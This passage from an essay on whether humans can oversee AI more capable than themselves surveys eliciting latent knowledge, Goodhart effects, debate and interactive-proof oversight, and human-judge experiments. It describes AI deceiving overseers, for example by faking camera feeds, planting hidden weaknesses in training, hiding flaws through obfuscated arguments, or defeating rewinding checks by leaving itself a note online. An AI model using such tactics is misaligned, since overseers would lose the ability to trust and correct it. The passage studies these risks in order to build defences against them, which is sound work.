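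People who take the first option reject premise 4, that oversight requires assessing decisions on their merits. They argue that overseers don't need to follow an AI's reasoning if they can judge its results. Medicine has often worked this way. Edward Jenner began vaccinating against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses, but parents could see whether vaccinated children caught the disease.

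### Four requirements

To judge a decision by its result, people must be able to see the result early enough to act on it, and they must be able to reverse it. They also need concepts with which to describe the result and say whether they want it.

Suppose the dam planner changes the opening hours of one sluice gate to keep a ferry channel deep enough for boats. The official reads the depth from a gauge that the planner does not control, and she knows by evening whether the change has worked. If the channel is too shallow, she can restore the old hours. Everyone involved understands the failure to be avoided, which is a stranded ferry. This case meets all four requirements, so the official can judge the change without knowing why the new hours work.

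Other parts of the plan could fail any one of them. If the planner empties a reservoir quickly, it can leave the slope of an earth dam saturated and weak while the slope still looks sound from the road. Engineers could find the weakness with buried instruments, but only if they had thought to install them. A plan that traps silt behind the dams may deprive the river's delta of it, so that the coast retreats over forty years. Anyone could see that retreat, but by the end of it the official and her successors will have approved forty annual plans.

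A third plan dries out a tributary for one spring, and a fish that spawns nowhere else dies out. The official learns exactly what was lost within the year, but she cannot bring the fish back. She needed to judge this result before it happened, which means judging a forecast.

Results can also become irreversible because people come to depend on whatever produced them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world in which AI systems have together become much more powerful than humans. People would have no alternative to these systems, which could stop anyone who tried to go back. On a smaller scale, a river authority that has dismissed its hydrologists may have nobody left who remembers how to run the dams without the planner.

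The fourth requirement would fail if, for example, a magistrate in the year 1300 were asked to approve a register of everyone's genes. He could not say whether he objected, because he would not know what a gene is or what anyone could learn from one. A patient teacher could probably have explained it to him. A result that people could not understand with any amount of teaching would be much worse, but nobody can give an example of one, because people would have to understand the example to recognize it.

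### Humans aligned with ants

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, avoids this difficulty with an analogy. He supposes that ants had been able to make humans serve them, and asks what arrangement the ants could have considered a success in terms of their own concepts. He assumes the technical problem is solved, so the humans faithfully do whatever the arrangement requires. He then writes seven short fictional memoirs by such humans, each living under a different arrangement.

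In the first case, the humans do only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop science, and they keep building bridges while a disease kills one colony after another. In the second case, the humans may act as they like, and they take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them next to the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

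The next three arrangements restrict the humans in different ways:

- They may study the world in their spare time but still serve the ants only through the old tasks. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies, and do nothing about it.
- They may inform the ants but not act for them, much as some researchers propose building AI that only answers questions. They can tell the ants where to find food, but they cannot explain infection.
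- They may act on what they have learned, provided that the ants can recognise each action. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but the rule forbids an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which they hold sacred. They cover other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth. The ants never learn that other planets exist, though they might have liked to settle them in slightly different hills. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because the ants would have to be different to understand such a choice. If the council instead maximised ant pleasure minus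 pain, it would be applying its own idea of what is good for ants.

The ants have no words to ask for an antifungal or forbid an anteater farm, so their trouble starts before there is any result to judge. In the fifth memoir, they can recognise everything the humans do, which is something like the rule a cautious overseer might want, but they lose their colonies as a result. Conitzer argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have options that human concepts fit badly, so people might be unable to instruct it sensibly.

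One reply is that people can judge an unfamiliar option by its effects on things they already value. An ant cannot understand an antifungal, but a living colony differs from a dead one in ways that matter to ants. The thirteenth-century readers could not follow Yudkowsky's air-conditioner design, but they could say whether they would like a cooler room. People are also far better equipped than ants, because they learn new concepts, build instruments and explain things to each other. The magistrate, for example, could have learned enough about genes to form an opinion.

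Conitzer considers the view that AI will end up only somewhat ahead of people, so that with effort and help they could still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He is sceptical because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence, and because they still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century of work on it. But quantum physics also supports the view that people can usefully judge results they could not have produced. Physicists who cannot picture what an electron does can still test predictions about it, and people who know no physics can still tell whether they want a working telephone.

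The reply is weaker when an option involves nothing that people have settled views about. An ant has no opinion on travelling near the speed of light, and people might be just as lost when considering some of a superintelligence's options. Conitzer thinks that much then depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence may be more likely than people to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving such choices to it. He adds that the right course might be to let humanity gradually die out, and suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy.

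Another weakness is that people who judge an option by its effects need to hear about all the effects that matter to them, and often only the AI knows what those are. The humans with the anteater farms, for example, could truthfully tell the ants that they had killed a record number of anteaters without mentioning the farms.

### Getting an AI to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a judge who knows exactly what she wants but sees only a measurement of it. She wants to keep a diamond safe in a vault full of sensors and automatic defences. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program searches for a sequence after which the predicted video still shows the diamond.

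Some action sequences keep the diamond in the vault. Another, the example in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, so the video looks perfect whether or not a thief has taken the real one. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent the screen, so it contains the information the judge needs. The problem is to train it to report this latent knowledge honestly.

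The obvious method is to ask the AI questions to which people already know the answers, and reward it for answering correctly. The AI could earn that reward either by reporting what it knows about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the same answers whenever the video is accurate. When the video is misleading, the people marking the answers are misled too, so they reward the AI for predicting their beliefs instead of reporting what it knows.

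More cameras, more time or an AI assistant would help the judge. Christiano and colleagues doubt that these would always be enough, because a plan might fool the better-equipped judge too. They want a training method that works even in the worst case. A counterexample therefore shows that a method could fail, but not how often.

The dam planner could fail in a similar way if it found a schedule that kept all thirty river gauges at normal levels because the flood left the channel above them and ran through the town. If the official judges plans by predicted gauge readings, she will approve this one. Residents would tell her about the flood within an hour of the water arriving, and faking every source of evidence in a busy valley would probably be harder than keeping the town dry. But she needed to know before the town flooded. The problem is therefore most serious for irreversible results,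 and for results that people can observe only through instruments that the system can affect.

If the AI answered honestly, the official could judge its plan without following the reasoning behind it. She could ask whether the town would flood and believe the answer. Honest answers would not help her with results she lacked the concepts to ask about.

### Optimising what people can measure

A measurement can be accurate and still mislead, because it stands in for something else people care about. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe without any AI suddenly seizing power. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime, by discouraging victims from coming forward.

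Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue than ones that are hard to measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises Christiano as claiming that this advantage is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions, so society will pursue measurable goals well past the point where they match what it wants. The critic is not convinced that this is likely enough to worry about, but does not claim a decisive objection.

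Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways relying too heavily on a metric makes it useless or harmful. The mildest is statistical. Suppose the official scores thousands of plans in a simulator, and each score is the plan's true merit plus an unrelated error, where merit and error are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of the top plan's lead in score over the average plan is then error. The plan will disappoint her, but she can still expect it to be better than average.

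A planner that searches harder may find plans that score well without being good, and these can do serious harm. If the official tells the planner to minimise the number of flooded houses, it might flood the same farmland every year until the families move away and there are no occupied houses left to flood. The annual counts would be accurate, easy to understand and on time, and they would meet all four requirements, yet the loss of the farming villages might go unnoticed for a decade. People therefore have to apply the requirements to what they care about, because a number used in its place may meet them even when the thing itself would not. Aristotle's householder has an advantage here because he lives in the house and can notice faults that nobody thought to measure.

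### What tracing requires a person to understand

Because results can mislead, it matters what somebody understands before the system acts. The tracing condition requires at least one person to have this understanding, which could plausibly be of each decision, the system's general capabilities, or the policy under which it operates.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify the second, and include the possible effects of using the system. They illustrate this with aircraft collision-avoidance systems. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default and have no time to evaluate the manoeuvre, although they can override it. Their responsibility goes back to an earlier moment, when they should have checked, or had others check, whether the system would let them do what they ought to do. Since pilots depend on engineers and inspectors for much of this checking, designers have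 a duty to make it possible.

This standard is easier to meet when a system can do only a few things. An aircraft that swerves to avoid another has a limited range of manoeuvres, so somebody can work out the possible effects beforehand. A planner that searches for options nobody has thought of has no such limit, so people would again face Conitzer's problem of having to foresee effects for which they may lack concepts. One remedy is to limit what the system can encounter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. Similarly, a river authority could let the planner set gate openings only within fixed limits. This would prevent some disasters but probably also exclude some of the best plans.

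Baum and colleagues focus on the policy, the written rules and values that the head of the research group gives her AI secretary, and they give a good reason for doing so. Over a week, the secretary declines many meetings, each with a sound excuse. Most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head would reject this pattern, but she could understand and approve every refusal without noticing it.

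The head's written policy may still misstate the reasons she has. Baum and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the reasons that actually count for or against an action, whatever motivates its user. Mentoring, for example, matters even in a week when the head forgets about it. But Veluwenkamp also notes that on some moral theories, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone, so a system's response to that reason does not show who controls the system. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in the policy belong to the head because of her roles. She has a reason to make time for these students because she is their supervisor. If that answer fails, tracing alone has to identify who is responsible, which makes it even more important that this person understands the system.

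Baum and colleagues also hold that the head must answer for harm within her role even if nobody could have foreseen it, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Whether she deserves blame is a separate matter. Their view makes clear who owes an explanation, but it does not give her the understanding to provide a good one. They acknowledge that written policies and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They also require that she be able to check the system's actions against her policy, which she could not do with a million justifications in a form no human can read. If developers cannot build systems that meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues think high-risk deployments should wait. A dam planner whose records no hydrologist could compare with the authority's policy would not meet them, so in that case they would agree with a defender of premise 4.

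### Reviewing the decisions behind software changes

Software engineers face a version of this problem when coding agents produce more changes than anyone can read, or changes too difficult for the reader to judge. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes that people then approve the project's recorded decisions and contracts instead of each change. Contracts are agreements between parts of a program about things like data formats and units. Automatic checks would compare every change with these decisions and contracts.

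In one invented example, a team decides not to store a price on customers' devices and records why. Months later, somebody asks an agent to make the program faster, and the agent does so by storing the price on the devices. The change works and passes its tests. A check against the record reveals the conflict, and the team must withdraw the change or replace the decision.

Gholinejad supports the proposal with a simple model of changes that rely on outdated information. Suppose each change relies on five recorded facts, and each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date. About 23% of changes (1 − 0.95^5) then rely on at least one outdated fact. Reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the affected ones they read. If the agent makes 100 changes a week, between four and five affected changes get through. If it makes 400, the reviewers read only 100 of them, and about 72 affected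 changes get through. An automatic check that covered all 400 and caught 90% of the affected ones would let through about nine.

Gholinejad's percentages are illustrations, not measurements. The model also assumes that reviewers' ability to spot errors stays constant as the agent improves, so it describes a gap in volume but not the gap in competence that premises 1 and 2 concern. Gholinejad labels the proposal as opinion and reports no measured effect for OSTEON, the tool built to carry it out. OSTEON's development history contains no decision records.

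The proposal also depends on people keeping the records up to date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public code repositories on GitHub and found that nearly half contained a file of instructions for coding agents. In the typical file that named locations in the repository, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on the counting method. Some of these mismatches are probably harmless. Files that had gone longer without an update while the code changed did not have more mismatches.

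Gholinejad also argues that the most capable agent need not have the authority to decide. A decision about a project trades off costs, risks and obligations that its owners have to answer for. An agent may predict the consequences better than any engineer and still not be entitled to choose between them. This is plausible, and it explains why the river official could keep the decision about the three farms even if the planner surpassed her in every relevant skill. But being entitled to decide doesn't mean she can decide well. If she has only the planner's word for what would happen to the farms and the town, the planner can determine her decision through what it tells her.

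People can read and approve a short decision much more easily than a long program. Something still has to check that the program follows the decision, and in the current version of OSTEON the coding agent does this itself. People who do not want to rely on the agent's review need a checker that can catch the agent's errors without being as capable as the agent.

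## What the theory of computation says about weak checkers

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can catch the errors of a much stronger problem-solver. Their results bear most directly on premise 1, which ties the ability to judge a decision to the ability to make it. In this theory, a checker is weak because it has little time or computing power, but it follows instructions perfectly and the claim it checks is stated exactly. Human overseers often have neither advantage.

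### Solutions that are easier to check than to find

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists distinguish producing a solution (generation) from checking one (verification). A problem belongs to the class P if the time a computer needs to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are outside P, which would make their solutions easy to check but hard to find.

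The checker may need help from whoever found the solution, which lecture slides from Stanford call a certificate. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two secret 300-digit primes, but nobody knows a practical way to tell whether someone else's 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes. If the person who made the number reveals the two primes, a laptop can confirm the claim almost at once.

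Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work at the time, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, probably including alignment research. For example, football fans can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He estimated that writing a paper for a leading machine-learning conference takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Even so, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, because they could make the same mistake.

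Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a string of digits is an encrypted dog. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run before review, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. These exceptions cover much of what an overseer of a superhuman AI would worry about. But his plan needs evaluation to stay easier only long enough to supervise a great deal of alignment research.

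### Questioning a stronger prover

Some true claims seem to have no short proof that a weak checker could read and verify. An argument that a player can force a win in a long board game, for example, must cover every reply the opponent could make, and there may be too many replies to write down. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a checker can sometimes learn more by asking questions than by reading a written proof. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks the prover questions, often chosen at random, then accepts or rejects the claim.

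In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. By repeating the test, she can become almost certain that the colours differ, although she cannot see the difference and does not learn which ball is red. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of premise 1.

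An interactive proof must have two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability.

IP is the class of problems that have such a proof when the verifier must work in polynomial time, the limit that defines P. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins many board games on boards of any size. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that IP = PSPACE. A verifier can therefore check a stronger machine's answer to any of these problems, even one that the verifier might need longer than the age of the universe to solve.

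However, this theorem depends on the verifier being able to write out the whole computation. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that it no longer holds if the computation consults a black box, which gives answers but has inner workings the verifier cannot examine. They use black boxes to represent human judgement or a large database. Whether the dam plan treats the three farms fairly is a question for human judgement, because nobody can turn it into arithmetic. Other theorems show that no efficient proof system of this sort can exist for arbitrary computations that consult black boxes.

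### Checking a matrix product

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that uses a little randomness to replace a lot of work. It applies to matrices, which are grids of numbers. River simulations, like most large scientific computations, rely heavily on matrix arithmetic.

Suppose an AI claims that the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B, is C. The verifier tosses a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If AB = C, the two lists always match, so a mismatch shows that the claim is false.

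For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), multiplying it by B and then by A gives (22, 50), while multiplying it by the AI's matrix gives (22, 51), so the verifier catches the error. The verifier also catches the error if r is (1, 1), but misses it for the other two possible lists, (0, 0) and (1, 0).

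A false product passes each round at most half the time. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row j and column k. If every coin toss except the one for position k is fixed, changing that toss changes entry j of D times r by the nonzero amount, so at most one of the toss's two values can make entry j zero, as passing requires. The probability that a false product passes ten independent rounds is therefore at most 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024.

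When n = 1,000, multiplying the matrices the ordinary way takes n³, or a billion, multiplications. Each round of the check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3n², or three million, multiplications. Ten rounds take 30 million, about 3% as many as multiplying the matrices.

If the verifier had instead spent those 30 million multiplications recalculating entries of C, at 1,000 multiplications each, it could have checked only 30,000 of the million entries. If only one entry were wrong, it would have had a 3% chance of finding it. Freivalds' check does much better because a single wrong entry makes the comparison fail for half of all possible lists.

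### Rare flaws

Most plans have no algebra that spreads errors out in this way. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. For ten sessions, the claim breaks down into 100 requirements, such as no speaker having to be in two rooms at once.

Suppose the schedule violates exactly one of its 100 requirements, and the organiser checks requirements at random, sometimes drawing the same one twice. Each draw misses the violation with probability 0.99, so k draws all miss it with probability 0.99^k. After 20 draws, there is still an 82% chance that she has missed it. She needs 299 draws to bring that chance below 5%. Checking each requirement once would find the violation for certain with about a third of the work.

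Spot checks work well when a bad plan contains many flaws, but they can easily miss a single flaw that ruins the plan. If the dam plan sets thirty gates every day for 120 days, it contains 3,600 settings. If only one of them is fatal, the official would need nearly 10,800 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. A deceptive planner would try to include as few flaws as possible.

Many proof systems deal with this by making the prover write out its work in an error-correcting code, which turns any two different messages into texts that differ in many places. An error that would have affected one line then affects a large share of the text, so a few random checks can find it. This method works only for computations that somebody has fully formalised.

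### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

A checker doesn't have to search an argument for a flaw if an opponent who knows where it is can point it out. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge working in polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs with one prover already achieve this, but Guan and colleagues note that the debate result still holds when the computation consults black boxes. The result can therefore cover arguments that depend partly on human judgement.

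A simple form of debate works by repeated halving. Suppose debater A claims that a program ends in a certain state after about a million steps, and debater B disagrees. A must state what the program's memory contained at the halfway point. If A's final answer is false, at least one half of A's account must contain an error, so B chooses a half to challenge, and A must state the midpoint of that half. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge checks without seeing most of the computation.

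The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, removed that assumption. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem directly (on the order of T log T steps for a problem that takes T steps), yet can still beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements is fixed, however long the computation is. Those judgements may be noisy, but the paper leaves open what happens if debaters exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

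Halving works because B can run the program and see which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, where B cannot do this. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many smaller ones. At least one of these must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

In their example, a number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A claims that the number is prime, divides the possible divisors into a thousand ranges, and asserts that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these assertions is false, because the number has exactly one prime factor below its square root. B can prove that the number is not prime with a quick test that does not reveal its factors, but to find the false assertion B would have to factor the number, which it cannot do. If B has to choose one range to challenge, it will almost certainly pick a true assertion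 and lose.

Here the judge could ask for the quick test, but most arguments have no such test. If she accepts every argument in which B cannot locate an error, A can win with obfuscated falsehoods. If she instead rejects an argument whenever B insists that it has an error somewhere, B can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has B estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of choosing one to attack. If one of a thousand assertions is false, B can give each a probability of 99.9%. Those estimates imply that the list probably contains an error, so A has not established its conclusion. To win, A would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but A cannot tell which assertion is false either.

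The guarantee also requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion does not change when the estimates change slightly. A thousand-step proof that any one error would ruin would seem to fail this condition. An honest debater might then need a different argument with several lines of support, and some truths may not have such an argument.

Guan and colleagues remove a different assumption, that one of the two debaters is truthful. They use a single AI as the prover, running on a machine that the verifier controls. The verifier saves a copy of the AI's state, asks one question, restores the saved copy and asks another, so the AI cannot adjust any answer to fit the other questions or its answers to them.

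Their protocol requires the computation to be robust, meaning that changing a small share of the black box's answers cannot change the result. If the result would stay the same even with 5% of the human judgements behind it wrong, then a false result requires more than 5% of them to be wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a wrong judgement, whether there were a thousand judgements or a billion.

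In their experiment, the black box was a classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the computation was a majority vote over up to 67 million such guesses. The verifier typically queried the classifier about 80 times. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that, for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have sampled about as many guesses itself without a prover. They also chose images for which the vote was robust.

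One of the paper's motivating examples may not be robust. In it, an AI reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company has broken. If a single email proves the offence, one wrong judgement about that email would change the verdict. The guarantee also fails if the AI can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores, so an agent with internet access could defeat it by leaving itself a note online.

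### Human checkers who make mistakes

These proofs assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly, or at least that its errors are not systematic. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the person may misread a check and that an honest AI may sometimes answer badly. The person checks one detail at a time and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim, and adds more if a false claim was unlikely to pass it. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

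Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. Even if every mistake she makes lets the false claim through, it passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The evidence value starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this bound. The first theorem is that if she accepts only when the value reaches 1/δ, she will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20.

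The second theorem concerns true claims. If an honest AI answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, and K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, she will accept a true claim with probability at least (a × c)^K, provided that she has time for K rounds. (The theorem also allows a and c to vary between rounds.)

More rounds therefore protect her against false claims but give her more chances to reject a true one. Suppose she uses Freivalds' check, so q is one half, and carries out each round correctly 90% of the time. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most 0.55, so she needs to require six passed rounds to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. Even if the AI always answers perfectly, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53% chance (0.9^6) of passing all six.

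When higher reliability is required, only a narrow range of check lengths may work. In one example with 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues allow at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. Only a check of exactly five rounds meets both targets. With four rounds, the person accepts too many false claims, and with six, they reject too many true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly misses the first target because Zhang and colleagues assume the person makes a mistake in this longer task about 6% of the time. If they assume the task is half as demanding, direct multiplication meets both targets too.

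Zhang and colleagues tested no humans, and the reliability figures in these examples are illustrative. They ran simulations in which a second language model played the verifier, but it did not carry out the prescribed checks or apply the threshold rule. Measuring c for real people may also be harder than running an ordinary accuracy test, because the theorem requires c to hold even when an AI gives accurate answers in the form that is hardest for the person to check. An average success rate on cooperative examples would therefore not be enough.

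### Properties that no program can always detect

Some results in the theory of computation seem to favour the pessimists. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, this rules out perfect bug finders, but only when one method has to work for all programs and all inputs.

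Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). If a procedure could always determine whether a program would harm people, it could also solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T and then, if T halts, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T halts, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T halts. They conclude that no procedure can contain every superintelligent program by checking in advance whether it will do harm.

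The proof is sound, but little about the capability gap follows from it. It applies equally to a human programmer's code and to a superintelligence's, and a superintelligent checker could not solve the halting problem either. The proof also leaves room for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A cautious authority could run only the programs that its checker can prove safe, though it would reject some safe ones. If the dam planner outputs a fixed list of 3,600 gate settings, the official can simulate the whole season, and the simulation is certain to finish.

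Finding and checking can differ in difficulty even where no general method exists. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers both discovering correct statements about a program and checking proposed statements. They find that discovery is harder.

### Wentworth and Christiano

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the halting problem in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* to argue that checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. He argues that people believe verification is easier because they think of problems in NP, and that this reasoning is circular because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

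Christiano replied that the person delegating the work doesn't have to accept hard cases. If they ask for a program that halts and receive one whose behaviour they cannot determine, they will send it back and ask for a clearer one. Another commenter described websites that do something similar. Because it is hard to verify that a piece of ordinary web-page code is harmless, these sites accept only a much simpler format from users.

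Wentworth answered that this works poorly against an adversary, who will look for cases that only seem clear. He thinks verification becomes hard when the checker has to be right about every input an opponent might choose. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If the penalty for missing one were death, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

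Christiano granted that it is very hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Overseers could therefore have other AI systems search for flaws, and then check only the flaws reported to them. He asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to recognise even after an explanation. He had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

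Wentworth replied that people would usually fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He also pointed to juries, which he considers so unreliable that they must often fail to recognise a flaw when a lawyer explains it to them. Another commenter objected that jurors may instead be misunderstanding or ignoring the legal standard. Christiano suggested looking at fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice claims that a system has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

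Both of them are right, but about different kinds of claim. An example can easily confirm that code has a flaw, but not that it has none. Debate is meant to turn the second kind of claim into the first by giving an opponent every incentive to find a flaw, so that its failure to find one counts as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the opponent can search, and an obfuscated argument is a case where a capable opponent searches honestly and fails. Christiano's approach therefore depends on how often one AI can hide flaws that an equally capable AI cannot find, and no theorem answers that question.

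Wentworth later named ease of verification as the main source of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had not noticed when he bought it. He expects the same to happen to people who delegate alignment research to AI, because they will not know what to look for. One commenter had found the opposite, that popular products usually contained clever features he had not appreciated. Neither offers more than an impression, but Wentworth does identify a gap in Christiano's reply, since a buyer who can return products he finds unclear will still keep a bad one that seems fine to him.

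### Decisions that fit the theorems

These guarantees apply to a real decision only if somebody states the claim precisely and keeps it fixed during the review. The claim must break down into pieces that the checker can judge reliably, and a false claim must have a known chance of failing each check. The records used for checking must also be out of the AI's reach.

Many administrative and technical decisions come close to this. An auditor can compare a company's ledger with bank statements, and a railway can check a timetable for trains that need the same platform at the same time. Engineers can verify large numerical calculations with methods like Freivalds' algorithm. The closest fit is mathematics in which the prover writes its proof in a language that a computer can check step by step.

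Other decisions fit this theory badly. In the comments on Wentworth's later post, one writer says he would not know how to verify even a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator would best serve his long-term values, because he does not understand those values well enough to check the proof's assumptions. Another commenter replied that this is not a computational problem, so it makes little sense to ask whether it belongs to NP. That seems right, so the theorems give no reason for optimism or pessimism about such choices. Zhang and colleagues also exclude contested judgements from their guarantees, along with claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

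Some decisions have a definite right answer but no practical way to check it. In another example from the same discussion, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that nobody can test before launch. If it fails, a worker may never find out whether his part caused the failure, because tracing the fault would be a large and costly project.

The dam plan contains both kinds of claim. The official could have a computer compare every gate setting with the safe limits, since the list is finite. She could verify that each reservoir's stored water changes by the inflow minus the outflow. She could also use the methods in this section to confirm that the AI ran the flood simulation correctly, without rerunning it. But a proof that the plan keeps the simulated valley dry does not show that the simulation matches the real valley.

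## Experiments with human judges

The guarantees that Zhang and colleagues prove depend on how reliably a person carries out each check, which only experiments can establish. Several research groups have asked people, often helped by an AI, to judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. The judge usually chooses between two or four answers, and the researchers already know which one is right.

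### Experts, non-experts and models

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not give the answers away. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the human scores. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, even though they had full web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts identified afterwards.

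These scores understate the gap, because people can guess. If people pick at random when they do not know an answer, a score of 34% means they knew 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means they knew 53%.

The best model of late 2023 scored 39%, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models passed the experts within roughly a year. *VeRA* (2026) tested sixteen models from 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest questions. They averaged 79%, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 86.7%. Newer models have probably scored higher. These scores can't be fairly compared with the experts' 65%, because Diamond includes only questions that both experts who checked them answered correctly. Still, a scientist overseeing a current model on questions like these is probably less likely than the model to know the answer.

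GPQA tests how well people find answers. A person might do much better at judging an answer once someone has laid out the arguments for and against it, but if the strong reading of premise 1 is correct, this will not help much.

### Working with an unreliable assistant

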